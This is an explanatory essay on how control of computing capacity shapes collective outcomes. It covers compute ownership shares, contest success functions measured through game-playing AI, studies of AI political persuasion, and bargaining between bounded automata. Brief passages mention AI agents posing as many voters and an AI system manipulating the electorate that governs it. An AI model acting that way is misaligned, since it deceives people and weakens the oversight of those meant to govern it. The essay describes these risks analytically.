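# The game theory of power when control of computing capacity decides collective outcomes

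## What it means for computing power to decide a collective outcome

Computing power, or compute for short, is the capacity to carry out calculations. A collective decision is a choice that affects several parties, such as a vote, a treaty, an industry's adoption of a technical standard or a settlement over who gets what. Compute plays a part in such a decision when the same parties, wanting the same things, would have reached a different result if compute had been distributed differently among them.

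Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several ways to analyse that part. Contest theory studies rivals who spend resources to win a prize, voting theory studies how much weight each voter has under a given rule, and bargaining theory studies the terms that parties reach when each could walk away. Economists and political scientists developed most of this work to explain wealth, weapons and company shares. The work is relevant to compute because advanced AI systems need enormous amounts of compute, and a handful of companies own most of the supply.

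### Why compute is easy to count and to own

*Computational Power and AI*, a guide by Vipra and West from the AI Now Institute, lists three meanings of "compute": the number of calculations that a task takes, the hardware alone, and the whole stack of chips, software, cabling, servers and cooling that lets thousands of chips work together. Engineers count calculations in floating point operations (FLOP), which are roughly single steps of arithmetic, and rate hardware by how many FLOP it can perform per second. Hardware capacity is usually the relevant quantity for questions of power, because a holder can use, lend or withhold it. A holder's compute share is its fraction of all the compute that matters for a given decision.

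AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute is the easiest of these inputs to control. A chip is a physical object with a finite throughput, so while one party runs a calculation on it, nobody else can use that capacity. Whoever possesses the chip can shut others out, even just by unplugging it. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, however, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner cannot recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

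Chips are also easy to count. An outsider can multiply their number by their rated speed and get a meaningful total, whereas no comparable figure exists for a research team's ability. Large data centres are hard to hide because they are big and use so much electricity, although some could sit underground or inside other industrial buildings. Very few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the making of the most advanced printing equipment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the chip supply chain, finds that concentration rises upstream, from AI models towards the things needed to build them. An owner of compute may depend on a supplier with an even stronger position.

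A compute share describes only one input to AI capability, though it is the easiest one to measure. Better ideas can get more capability out of the same chips. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as researchers already had.

### Who holds AI compute in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that five "hyperscalers", companies with very large data centres, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly a quarter of the world total, or about five million H100 equivalents. Epoch converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak rate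 of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, an opinion article on control of compute as a source of private power, mistakenly attributes the 71 percent to the four companies other than Meta.

When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits those chips to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts use separately, for five leading developers at the end of 2025. The second column below gives Epoch's median estimates. The shares are those estimates divided by a world total of about 20 million, which assumes that Google's five million is a quarter of the total.

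| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Share among the five | Rough share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 3% |

OpenAI's share is near zero counting chips owned, about 9 percent counting chips in use worldwide, and about 28 percent counting chips in use among direct rivals. The 28 percent figure is probably the most informative for a race to build the best model, and the near-zero figure for a dispute with the companies that rent OpenAI its chips. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind, about 1 million to 2.5 million, contains OpenAI's entire likely range of about 1.25 million to 2.2 million. The remaining compute, well over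 half of the total, goes to other uses, including advertising systems, search features and ordinary cloud customers. Epoch AI likewise judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier development.

National shares also depend on the method. By Epoch's count, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a separate estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to 8 or 9 percent. A third estimate, which uses customs records to trace where chips ended up, puts 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

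Any such number can also mislead because one chip may suit a given job better than another with the same rating. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training models, where raw speed is usually the limit. Memory and the links between chips matter more for running models as agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for that kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute by the standard measure grew 2.6-fold. Shares also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about three fifths of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old, so a company that stopped buying would lose more than half of its share within a year.

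### Four routes from compute to a decision

Computing power can decide a collective outcome only if something connects it to the choice. This can happen in four main ways.

Computing power decides a collective outcome most directly when a rule gives weight to compute itself. In proof-of-work, the system behind Bitcoin and the best-known example, participants win the right to add entries to a shared record in proportion to the calculations they perform. They don't have to persuade or defeat anyone, because the rule assigns influence by calculations, much as a company's charter assigns votes by shares. Such rules are rare outside cryptocurrencies.

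Where a rule counts people, accounts or comments, a holder of compute can inflate the count by running thousands of AI agents that register, write in and vote as if each were a separate person. How well this works depends heavily on how well the organisers can tell agents from people. The holder could also use AI to sway existing voters. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a formal model of how groups might govern AI agents, leaves open one version of this problem, in which an AI system manipulates the electorate that governs it.

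An actor can also use compute to win a contest whose result binds the losers, though nobody votes. Several companies may race to build the model that everyone else adopts, or two states may compete for a military advantage. Much collective choice about AI already takes this form. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the organisations that control compute also control the agenda for what developers build and evaluate. Others can object, but without comparable resources they cannot easily build an alternative.

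The remaining route is a threat in bargaining, which depends on how easily an owner can exclude others. A cloud company can refuse to renew a contract, raise the price or put another customer first. It may never need to, because a customer with nowhere else to go will take the possibility into account. The idea is much older than AI. In 1945, as *Artificial Intelligence* recounts, the economist Albert Hirschman described how a large state could steer its trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence this created. The strength of the threat also depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if the bargaining fails. A cloud company that would struggle to replace its largest customer has a weaker threat than its chip count suggests. Rivals may even rent capacity from each other. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic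 and Google.

*Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) surveys earlier work on power and finds a shared idea of influence over outcomes through rules, resources, timing or threats. Timing can strengthen any of the other three, so it is not treated as a separate route. A holder of computing capacity that gets its chips a year early may win a contest or sign up tenants before its rivals can respond.

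### A small game

In all four routes, the parties anticipate one another's choices, and game theory has a standard vocabulary for this. Suppose two cloud companies, North and South, own equal amounts of compute, and an industry body will adopt the technical standard of whichever company has more. The standard is worth $10 billion to the two companies together. The winner gets $8 billion, and the loser, which can still sell compatible services, gets $2 billion. If the companies are level, the body tosses a coin, so each gets $5 billion on average. Before the decision, each company chooses, without knowing the other's choice, to hold at its present size, which costs nothing, or to build a new data centre, which costs $2 billion.

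North and South are the players. Holding and building are their strategies, and each player's payoff is what it has left at the end. The table shows North's payoff first.

| | South holds | South builds |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **North builds** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If South holds, North gets 6 by building and 5 by holding. If South builds, North gets 3 by building and 2 by holding. Building is therefore North's best response in both cases, and by symmetry it is also South's. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's choice is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both companies to build. Each then gets 3 instead of the 5 it would have had if both had held,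 because each has spent 2 on building without gaining an advantage over the other.

The prize here is winner-take-most, meaning that whoever is ahead gets the larger part, however small the lead. Whether the companies race depends on how large that part is. Let the winner receive *w* and the loser 10 − *w*. Building changes a company's payoff from 5 to *w* − 2 if its rival holds, and from 10 − *w* to 3 if its rival builds, a gain of *w* − 7 in both cases. Both companies therefore build when *w* is above 7 and hold when it is below 7. With a split of 6 to 4, the race does not start, even though the companies, the chips and the cost of a data centre are unchanged.

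### Resources and influence

A holder's influence is how much it can change the outcome of a collective decision, and this can be very different from its share of compute. Suppose that two holders vote by majority, with votes in proportion to compute, and one has 51 percent and the other 49. The larger holder decides every vote, so the smaller has no influence, even though their shares differ by only two points. To work out a holder's influence, one has to know the rules and the other parties' positions as well as the holdings.

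De Luca describes a general way to do this, due to Görlach and Motz (2024). The researcher replaces one player's preferences with different ones, solves the game again and measures how far the outcome moves, then compares this with how far it would move if all the players adopted the new preferences. In the 51–49 vote, the larger holder scores 1 and the smaller holder 0. Applied to voting in general, the method reproduces the classical power indices, which measure how often a voter's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. De Luca objects that the researcher has some discretion in choosing the replacement preferences. That is a fair objection to exact scores, but we can still ask whether the outcome would have changed if a given holder had wanted something else.

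Suppose three holders, A, B and C, have 45, 35 and 20 percent of the compute that matters for some decision. Which of them has the most power, and by how much, depends on the route by which compute decides the outcome. Under a proof-of-work rule, A can expect to add 45 of every 100 entries and C 20. In a majority vote weighted by compute, no holder can pass a motion alone but any two can, so C's support is worth as much as A's. If each holder uses compute to produce voters, efficiency may matter more than size. For example, if each of A's agents needs three times as much compute as each of C's, C can field 20 agents for every 15 of A's. In a contest, A's lead may barely improve its chance of winning or make winning almost certain, depending on the contest success function, the formula that converts the compute each side commits into its chance of winning. In bargaining, C may get the best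 terms if A cannot finish a project without C's chips and C has other customers waiting.

Few of the models behind such results are about compute itself. *Resourced Authority* is an exception, but it studies the reverse relationship, in which participants vote on whether to release a metered compute budget to an AI agent. In the efficient equilibrium, the budget is released when the effective number of supporters times the intensity of their support exceeds the same product for the opponents by more than a set margin. The design deliberately weakens the link between resources and influence, so broad support can authorise a release that a few wealthy participants would reject.

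Most of the other models come from work on wealth, arms and shares, and each fits compute only in part. Money spent on a contest is gone, but chips used in one are still there afterwards, though somewhat older, and their owner has lost only the electricity and the other work they could have done. Arms can destroy a rival's arms, while one company's computing usually does no damage to another's data centre. Shares, like compute, can be counted, sold and pooled, but the law attaches votes to shares, whereas a chip carries a vote only if some rule gives it one.

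## How much extra computing power raises the chance of winning

The contest success function, which can take more than one form, determines how much a lead in compute improves a holder's chance of winning. Researchers can measure this relationship directly in game-playing AI by giving versions of the same program different amounts of compute and having them play each other.

### The ratio form and the difference form

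Suppose that one side commits an amount of compute *x* and the other commits *y*. Under the ratio form of the contest success function, the first side's chance of winning is

*p* = *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits this formula to the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how much people spend to win a prize, such as a government favour. *p* can also stand for a side's share of a prize that the two divide.

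The exponent *m* is the contest's decisiveness. The odds of winning equal (*x*/*y*)ᵐ, so if one side has twice the compute of the other, its odds are about 1.4 to 1 when *m* is 0.5, 2 to 1 when *m* is 1, and 16 to 1 when *m* is 4. The table gives the larger side's chance of winning for three leads. In the first, holder A has 45 percent of the compute and holder B has 35 percent.

| Lead in compute | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 4 |
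|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 35 | 53% | 56% | 73% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 94% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.99% |

For a 90% chance of winning, a holder needs 81 times its rival's compute when *m* is 0.5, 9 times as much when *m* is 1, and 1.7 times as much when *m* is 4. In the limit as *m* goes to infinity, the side with more compute always wins, however small its lead. The race between North and South to build data centres was a contest of this kind.

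With any number of rivals, each side's chance of winning is its *x*ᵐ divided by the sum of *x*ᵐ for all sides. If A, B and C compete for one prize with 45, 35 and 20 percent of the compute, their chances equal their shares when *m* is 1. Their chances are 71, 26 and 3 percent when *m* is 4, and 39, 35 and 26 percent when *m* is 0.5. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with *m* above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with *m* below 1 "poor-rewarding". The same threshold affects whether a lead can reinforce itself, as a later section discusses.

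Hirshleifer notes that one can also multiply each side's resources by a measure of how effectively it uses them. If B's software gets 30 percent more out of each chip, B's 35 counts as 45.5 and A's lead disappears.

Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, makes the outcome depend on the gap between the two sides' resources:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

Here exp(*z*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*, and *k* has the same role as *m*. With *k* = 0.04, one of the values that Hirshleifer plots, a side with 45 units against 35 wins 60 percent of the time. If both amounts grow tenfold, to 450 and 350, its chance rises to 98 percent, whereas the ratio form would leave it unchanged. A side that commits nothing against a rival with 45 units still has about a 14 percent chance under the difference form, but always loses under the ratio form.

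Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit wars fought on an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons stay effective. The difference form fits better where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, or the winner tires. A small AI developer may have a similar refuge if its customers cannot easily switch to a bigger competitor.

Applying the difference form to the logarithm of each side's compute gives exactly the ratio form, with *k* becoming *m*. The choice between the two forms therefore depends on whether performance rises in proportion to compute or to its logarithm. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) shows the same distinction in a model of lobbying, where a neutral official compares noisy evidence from each side and picks the option that looks better supported. The model gives the ratio form if evidence grows with the logarithm of spending, and the exponential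 formula behind the difference form if evidence grows in proportion to spending.

For compute, the logarithm usually fits better. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power. Ten times the computing power went with three-day temperature forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate, and with predicted protein structures that scored 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. To get a value for *m* from these figures, we would also need to know how better performance affects the chance of winning, such as how often a forecaster who is a third of a degree more accurate wins the contract.

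Another argument for the ratio form treats compute as a supply of attempts. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with twice as many draws as its only rival wins two thirds of the time, which is the ratio form with *m* = 1. A research race may work like this if each experiment is an independent try at the best idea. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes Tullock's contests, innovation contests and patent races as closely related contests that one model of noisy performance can produce. But if a laboratory's experiments repeat one another more as its compute grows, its useful draws increase more slowly than its compute, and *m* falls below 1.

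### Measurements from games

Most measurements of decisiveness come from games, where researchers record strength as an Elo rating, which chess players also use. The gap between two players' ratings gives each player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated player.

In the clearest case, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The models learned by AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network improves by playing against itself while searching through possible moves. Jones varied the network size, training length and board size, then played saved versions of the models against one another, with 1,024 games for each pair. Between random and perfect play, the best achievable rating rose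 by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute.

On this slope, a tenfold lead in compute produces a gap of 500 points, which means odds of 10 to the power 500/400, or about 18 to 1. The ratio form gives odds of 10ᵐ for the same lead, so *m* is 500/400 = 1.25. With this value, A has a 58 percent chance of winning against B, compared with 56 percent if chances were proportional to compute. Jones compares Hex to the game of random draws and offers the rule of thumb that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. That rule corresponds to *m* = 1, while the fitted slope implies a slightly higher figure, 70 percent.

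Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, worked out the general conversion, in which *m* is the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. They trained AlphaZero players for the board games Connect Four and Pentago and found an exponent *m* of 0.55 for both. This means a player with ten times the compute wins 78 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent in Hex. They could not explain the difference but suggest it may come from the games themselves or from the networks, since Jones varied network depth and they did not.

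Older records of game-playing programs mostly point to values between those two. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and of 246 points in Go. These are correlations, and some of the gain may come from better programming methods developed over the same years. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a figure for the effect of speed alone on Stockfish, a leading chess program, equivalent to about 329 points for a tenfold speed-up.

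Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) later measured the relationship outside board games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained agents in two video games, the shooter Starpilot and the exploration game Craftax. Each agent played the same set of levels separately, and the researchers counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner, much as a buyer might compare two companies' models on the same tasks. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training compute.

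Those slopes come from training budgets of up to 10¹⁷ operations. At a hundred times that budget, the agents fell about 80 points short of the prediction in both games. The last tenfold increase in budget added only about 200 points in Starpilot and 100 in Craftax, which would put *m* nearer 0.5 and 0.25, respectively, at the largest budgets. One step is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but it is a reason to extrapolate cautiously. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that one scaling law holds in every environment.

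Chess shows more clearly how decisiveness can change within a single game. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained one model for two and a half days, then varied how many continuations it searched before each move. The model reached 2,456 Elo with 100 continuations, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first tenfold increase added 469 points, the second 189 and the third 137. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way, so the last two gains may not differ, but the first was clearly larger. At the two largest budgets, the model also explored several lines at once, which may have weakened its play.

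| Game | How compute was used | Elo gain per tenfold compute | Decisiveness (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training | 500 | 1.25 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 220 | 0.55 |
| Starpilot | Training | 241 | 0.60 |
| Craftax | Training | 224 | 0.56 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | Play | 242 | 0.61 |
| Stockfish | Play | 329 | 0.82 |
| Braun's model, 100 to 1,000 searches | Play | 469 | 1.17 |
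| Braun's model, 10,000 to 100,000 searches | Play | 137 | 0.34 |

Most of these values are below 1, so in most of the games a lead in compute produced a proportionally smaller lead in the odds of winning. None is close to 4. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used about 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. In a contest between the two, OpenAI would win 65 percent of the time if *m* were 0.6 and nearly 80 percent of the time if *m* were 1.25. Nobody has measured *m* for a race between AI developers, so these percentages are only illustrations.

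A single number cannot always describe how much extra compute helps. In Hex and Connect Four, extra compute stops helping once a program plays perfectly. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in Checkers and Oware, larger networks grew stronger up to a point and then weaker. The largest networks were better at judging positions late in the game but worse at judging early ones, which mattered more. Elo ratings also assume that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. As Jones points out, this assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, and it could fail in a conflict where each strategy has its own counter.

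A holder's chance of winning also depends on how it divides its compute between training and use. Jones found that in the board game Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in compute during play. A rival with a less thoroughly trained model can therefore partly compensate by running it for longer, if it has spare chips when the contest takes place.

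### Why a benchmark can hide a lasting lead

These measurements describe a contest at one moment. Over several years, a smaller developer also benefits from better chips and algorithms, and might catch up. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask when that would happen. They compare a frontier developer that keeps increasing its spending on training with a "meek" one whose budget stays the same. Both get the same improvements in hardware and algorithms, which increase their effective compute (raw compute multiplied by those improvements). The meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the frontier developer's by a larger factor *b*. In the paper's illustration, *a* is about 3.8 and *b* about 11.4, so the ratio of the frontier developer's effective compute to the meek developer's triples every year.

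Let *P*(*C*) be the score that a model with effective compute *C* gets on some metric, and assume that more compute never lowers it. If both developers start from *C*₀ and their effective compute grows each year by factors of *a* and *b*, with *b* > *a* > 1, the gap between their scores after *t* years is *P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀). A metric is meek if this gap eventually shrinks to zero for every starting point and every such pair of growth factors, and mighty otherwise. On a mighty metric, the gap may keep growing or settle at a constant size.

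Any metric with an upper bound, such as a test marked out of 100, is meek. Neither developer's score ever falls, and each developer's effective compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same ceiling. The frontier developer gets near it first, and the gap widens for a time before it closes.

For unbounded metrics, the boundary between meek and mighty is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If the score is log *C*, the gap is *t* times (log *b* − log *a*), which grows every year. If the score is log log *C*, the gap is the logarithm of a ratio that approaches log *b* / log *a* as *t* grows, so the gap settles at a constant. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, given a mild condition that rules out endless irregular swings in its growth. Going from 10¹³ operations to 10²⁶ raises log log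 *C* by only about 0.7, so almost any unbounded metric that people would care about is mighty.

Measures of game performance can be mighty, with no ceiling, or meek, with one. Elo ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each player a strength. A player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Under the ratio form, strength is compute to the power *m*. Strength is a mighty metric because it has no ceiling in principle, although perfect play imposes a limit in some games. A win rate against a fixed opponent is meek because it cannot exceed 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, and a supercomputer has no advantage for that purpose.

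Rivals compete with each other, however, and a benchmark against a fixed opponent can hide a large gap between them. Suppose that the fixed opponent has a strength of 1, a meek developer's model 100 and a frontier developer's model 10,000. The two models win 99 percent and 99.99 percent of their games against the fixed opponent, so a benchmark based on those games would show them almost level. But the frontier model would win 99 percent of games against the meek developer's model, because only the ratio of their strengths matters. If the ratio of compute triples every year and *m* is 0.6, the frontier developer wins 66 percent of such games after one year and 88 percent after three. With *m* = 1.25, the figures are 80 and 98 percent.

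A small difference between high scores on an ordinary test can reflect a similar lead. Suppose one model gets 99 percent of steps right and another gets 99.9 percent. If a task fails at the first mistake, the better model has an even chance of finishing about 690 steps in a row, and the other only about 69. In a contest where the first model to make a mistake loses, the better model would be favored to win by about ten to one.

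A lasting advantage of this kind can still take a great deal of compute to gain. Under a standard scaling law for language models, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Decisiveness in the contest over mistakes would then be only about 0.15, and a side with ten times as much compute as its rival would win 59 percent of the time. A metric can therefore be mighty even when any realistic lead in compute gives the larger holder only a slight edge.

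Fogelson and colleagues do not apply their theorems to contests where only rank counts, because their metrics depend on one developer's compute, while rank depends on everyone's. They also warn that the frontier developer's spending may grow more slowly if revenue fails to keep up. The ratio of its compute to its rivals' could then shrink, along with its advantage in a head-to-head contest. For now, how to interpret a benchmark depends on the kind of contest it represents. If a government wants a model that reliably meets a fixed need, small developers will probably catch up. If it wants to defeat an adversary that is also improving, a shrinking gap on the benchmark is weak evidence that the adversary has caught up.

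### Persuasion

Many collective decisions depend on what people believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI models could shift political opinions. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, the models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference between the final opinions of the people it tried to persuade and those of a control group.

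The researchers compared 17 base models whose training compute spanned more than four orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Among open models that the researchers tuned for conversation in the same way, the increase was 1.83 points. Among models that companies tuned by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so it is unclear whether scale had any effect there.

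Post-training, the training that shapes how a base model behaves, mattered more than scale. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a developer would need roughly 160 times as much compute to gain as much from scale. The researchers also had a small open model write at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, then sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

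In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can match massive proprietary ones. If so, having more compute gives less of an advantage in persuasion than in Hex. The experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because the small model needed a second, large model, a version of GPT-4o, to choose its replies in every conversation.

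Newer models are more persuasive overall. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models released in late 2025 moved opinions more than campaign ads did, whereas earlier work had found older models about as persuasive as the ads. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that a frontier model outperformed expert human persuaders who had prepared and had incentives to win. Neither result isolates the effect of compute, because developers also changed their training methods.

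The 1.59 points measure movement on a scale of agreement, so they can't be read as a value of *m*. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 may still vote the same way. The same effect could change the result of a nearly even referendum but make no difference to one split 60 to 40. The experiments also compare persuasion with no persuasion, while in a real campaign the other side would have AI models too. The effects fade as well, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month.

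Computing power may help a campaign more by increasing the number of conversations it can run than by making each one more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that the reach of digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. A holder with ten times the chips could run about ten times as many conversations with the same model, but only if ten times as many people were willing to talk to it.

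Estimating *m* for political campaigns would require experiments in which two persuaders with different amounts of compute compete for the same audience, which then votes. Decisiveness needs to be measured separately in each domain, since it ranges from about 0.3 to 1.25 even among games. Ideally, the experiments would test several sizes of lead and hold the rivals' methods constant. Negotiation also needs its own experiments because both parties can gain from a deal.

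## What more computing power buys at the negotiating table

Two negotiators who both gain from a deal still compete over how to divide the gain. A party with more compute can evaluate more offers, track more of the other side's past behaviour and predict its next move more accurately. These abilities help when success depends on outguessing the other side, but they can be a disadvantage when a party would do better by refusing to concede.

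### Strategies as machines

Game theorists usually study limited computation through repeated games, in which the same players play the same small game repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. The standard model of a limited player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current one and the other player's latest action. The complexity of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry it out.

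A machine that always refuses needs one state. A machine that cooperates until the other side cheats, then never cooperates again, needs two, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine that makes a concession every hundredth round needs 100 states to count the rounds.

Limits on counting can help both players. When a prisoner's dilemma, such as the race between North and South to build data centres, is repeated a known number of times, fully rational players never cooperate. Each would defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Neyman shows in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that cooperation becomes possible once the size of the players' machines is limited, even if the limit is very large, because a machine that cannot count to the last round cannot save its defection for the end.

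### How much larger a machine must be

Ben-Porath (1993) asked in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* how large a machine must be to exploit a smaller one in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins a dollar from the other if the choices match and loses a dollar if they differ. Either player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random, so the value of the game is zero.

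Suppose the players choose their machines, possibly at random, and the machines then play the game repeatedly forever. The smaller machine has *n* states and the larger has *Q*(*n*). Ben-Porath proved that if ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* tends to zero as *n* grows, the average payoff approaches the value of the game played once, so the larger machine's advantage disappears. Every polynomial meets this condition, even *n*¹⁰.

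The smaller player defends itself by drawing a random sequence of *n* heads and tails and repeating it forever. The larger machine begins each repetition in one of its *Q*(*n*) states, and each state fixes a plan for guessing the next *n* choices. Any given plan is right about half the time, and its chance of doing much better shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. With *n* = 1,000, a plan has less than two chances in a billion of being right on 600 or more choices. A machine with a million states has a million plans, but the chance that at least one of them does that well is still less than one in 500.

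A machine exponentially larger than its rival has enough plans to succeed. Ben-Porath constructed one that identifies its rival from the rival's moves, then plays the best reply forever. Neyman shows that if the smaller machine has *n* states, exp(*Kn*) states are enough for the larger one, for any *K* above the logarithm of the number of actions available to the smaller player. In matching pennies, a size that grows slightly faster than 2ⁿ is enough. The smaller player can therefore offset each doubling of the larger machine by adding roughly one state.

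Ben-Porath also extended the result to games in which both players can gain. When there are two players and one's machine is less than exponentially larger than the other's, the possible equilibria approach those of players with unlimited computing power. These include every feasible division that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, so having the larger machine does not guarantee a better division.

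This is less reassuring for a small holder of compute than it sounds, because even a small memory provides many states. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible configurations, and each counts as a state. A program can beat the random sequence of 1,000 choices by recording it, which takes about 1,000 bits, and playing against the recording, which any phone could do. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe an efficient algorithm that learns to beat any finite automaton at matching pennies, in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. However, a player who tosses a fresh coin before every round is safe against any amount of compute.

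Ben-Porath's measure also leaves out the work of finding a good strategy. He assumes each player can consider every strategy its machine can run. For an AI system, much of that search happens in training, so a developer could have a large compute advantage that the theorem does not cover.

### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a more extreme inequality, between a player limited to finite automata and one with no limit. They required the automata to be connected, meaning that the machine can get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang explain that this rules out "vengeful" machines, which punish the other player forever for something it did before it could have known better. One example is the two-state machine that never cooperates again once the other player cheats.

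Under this condition, the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any alternative against every machine it might face. Roughly, it works out which machine it is playing and then gives the best reply. Gilboa and Samet show that in a zero-sum game the unlimited player can hold the limited one to its security level, the most that the limited player can guarantee itself with a fixed choice of action. But in some other games the limited player can exploit this adaptability, a tactic they call blackmail. It picks a machine to which the unlimited player's best reply is one that suits the limited player, and the unlimited player gives that reply.

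The game of Chicken illustrates this. Suppose North and South share a power line, and each month both decide whether to insist on priority or yield. If both insist, neither gets any power. The table gives their payoffs in millions of dollars, North's first.

| | South yields | South insists |
|---|---|---|
| **North yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company's best response is the opposite of what the other does. If the game is played once, there are two equilibria in which one company insists and the other yields, and a third in which each insists with probability 1/2 and gets 2 on average.

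Now suppose South can run only a one-state machine that always insists, while North can predict South perfectly and adapt. North can get 0 by insisting or 1 by yielding, so it yields every month. South gets 4, the highest payoff in the table. North gets 1, which it could have guaranteed itself by yielding without any calculation.

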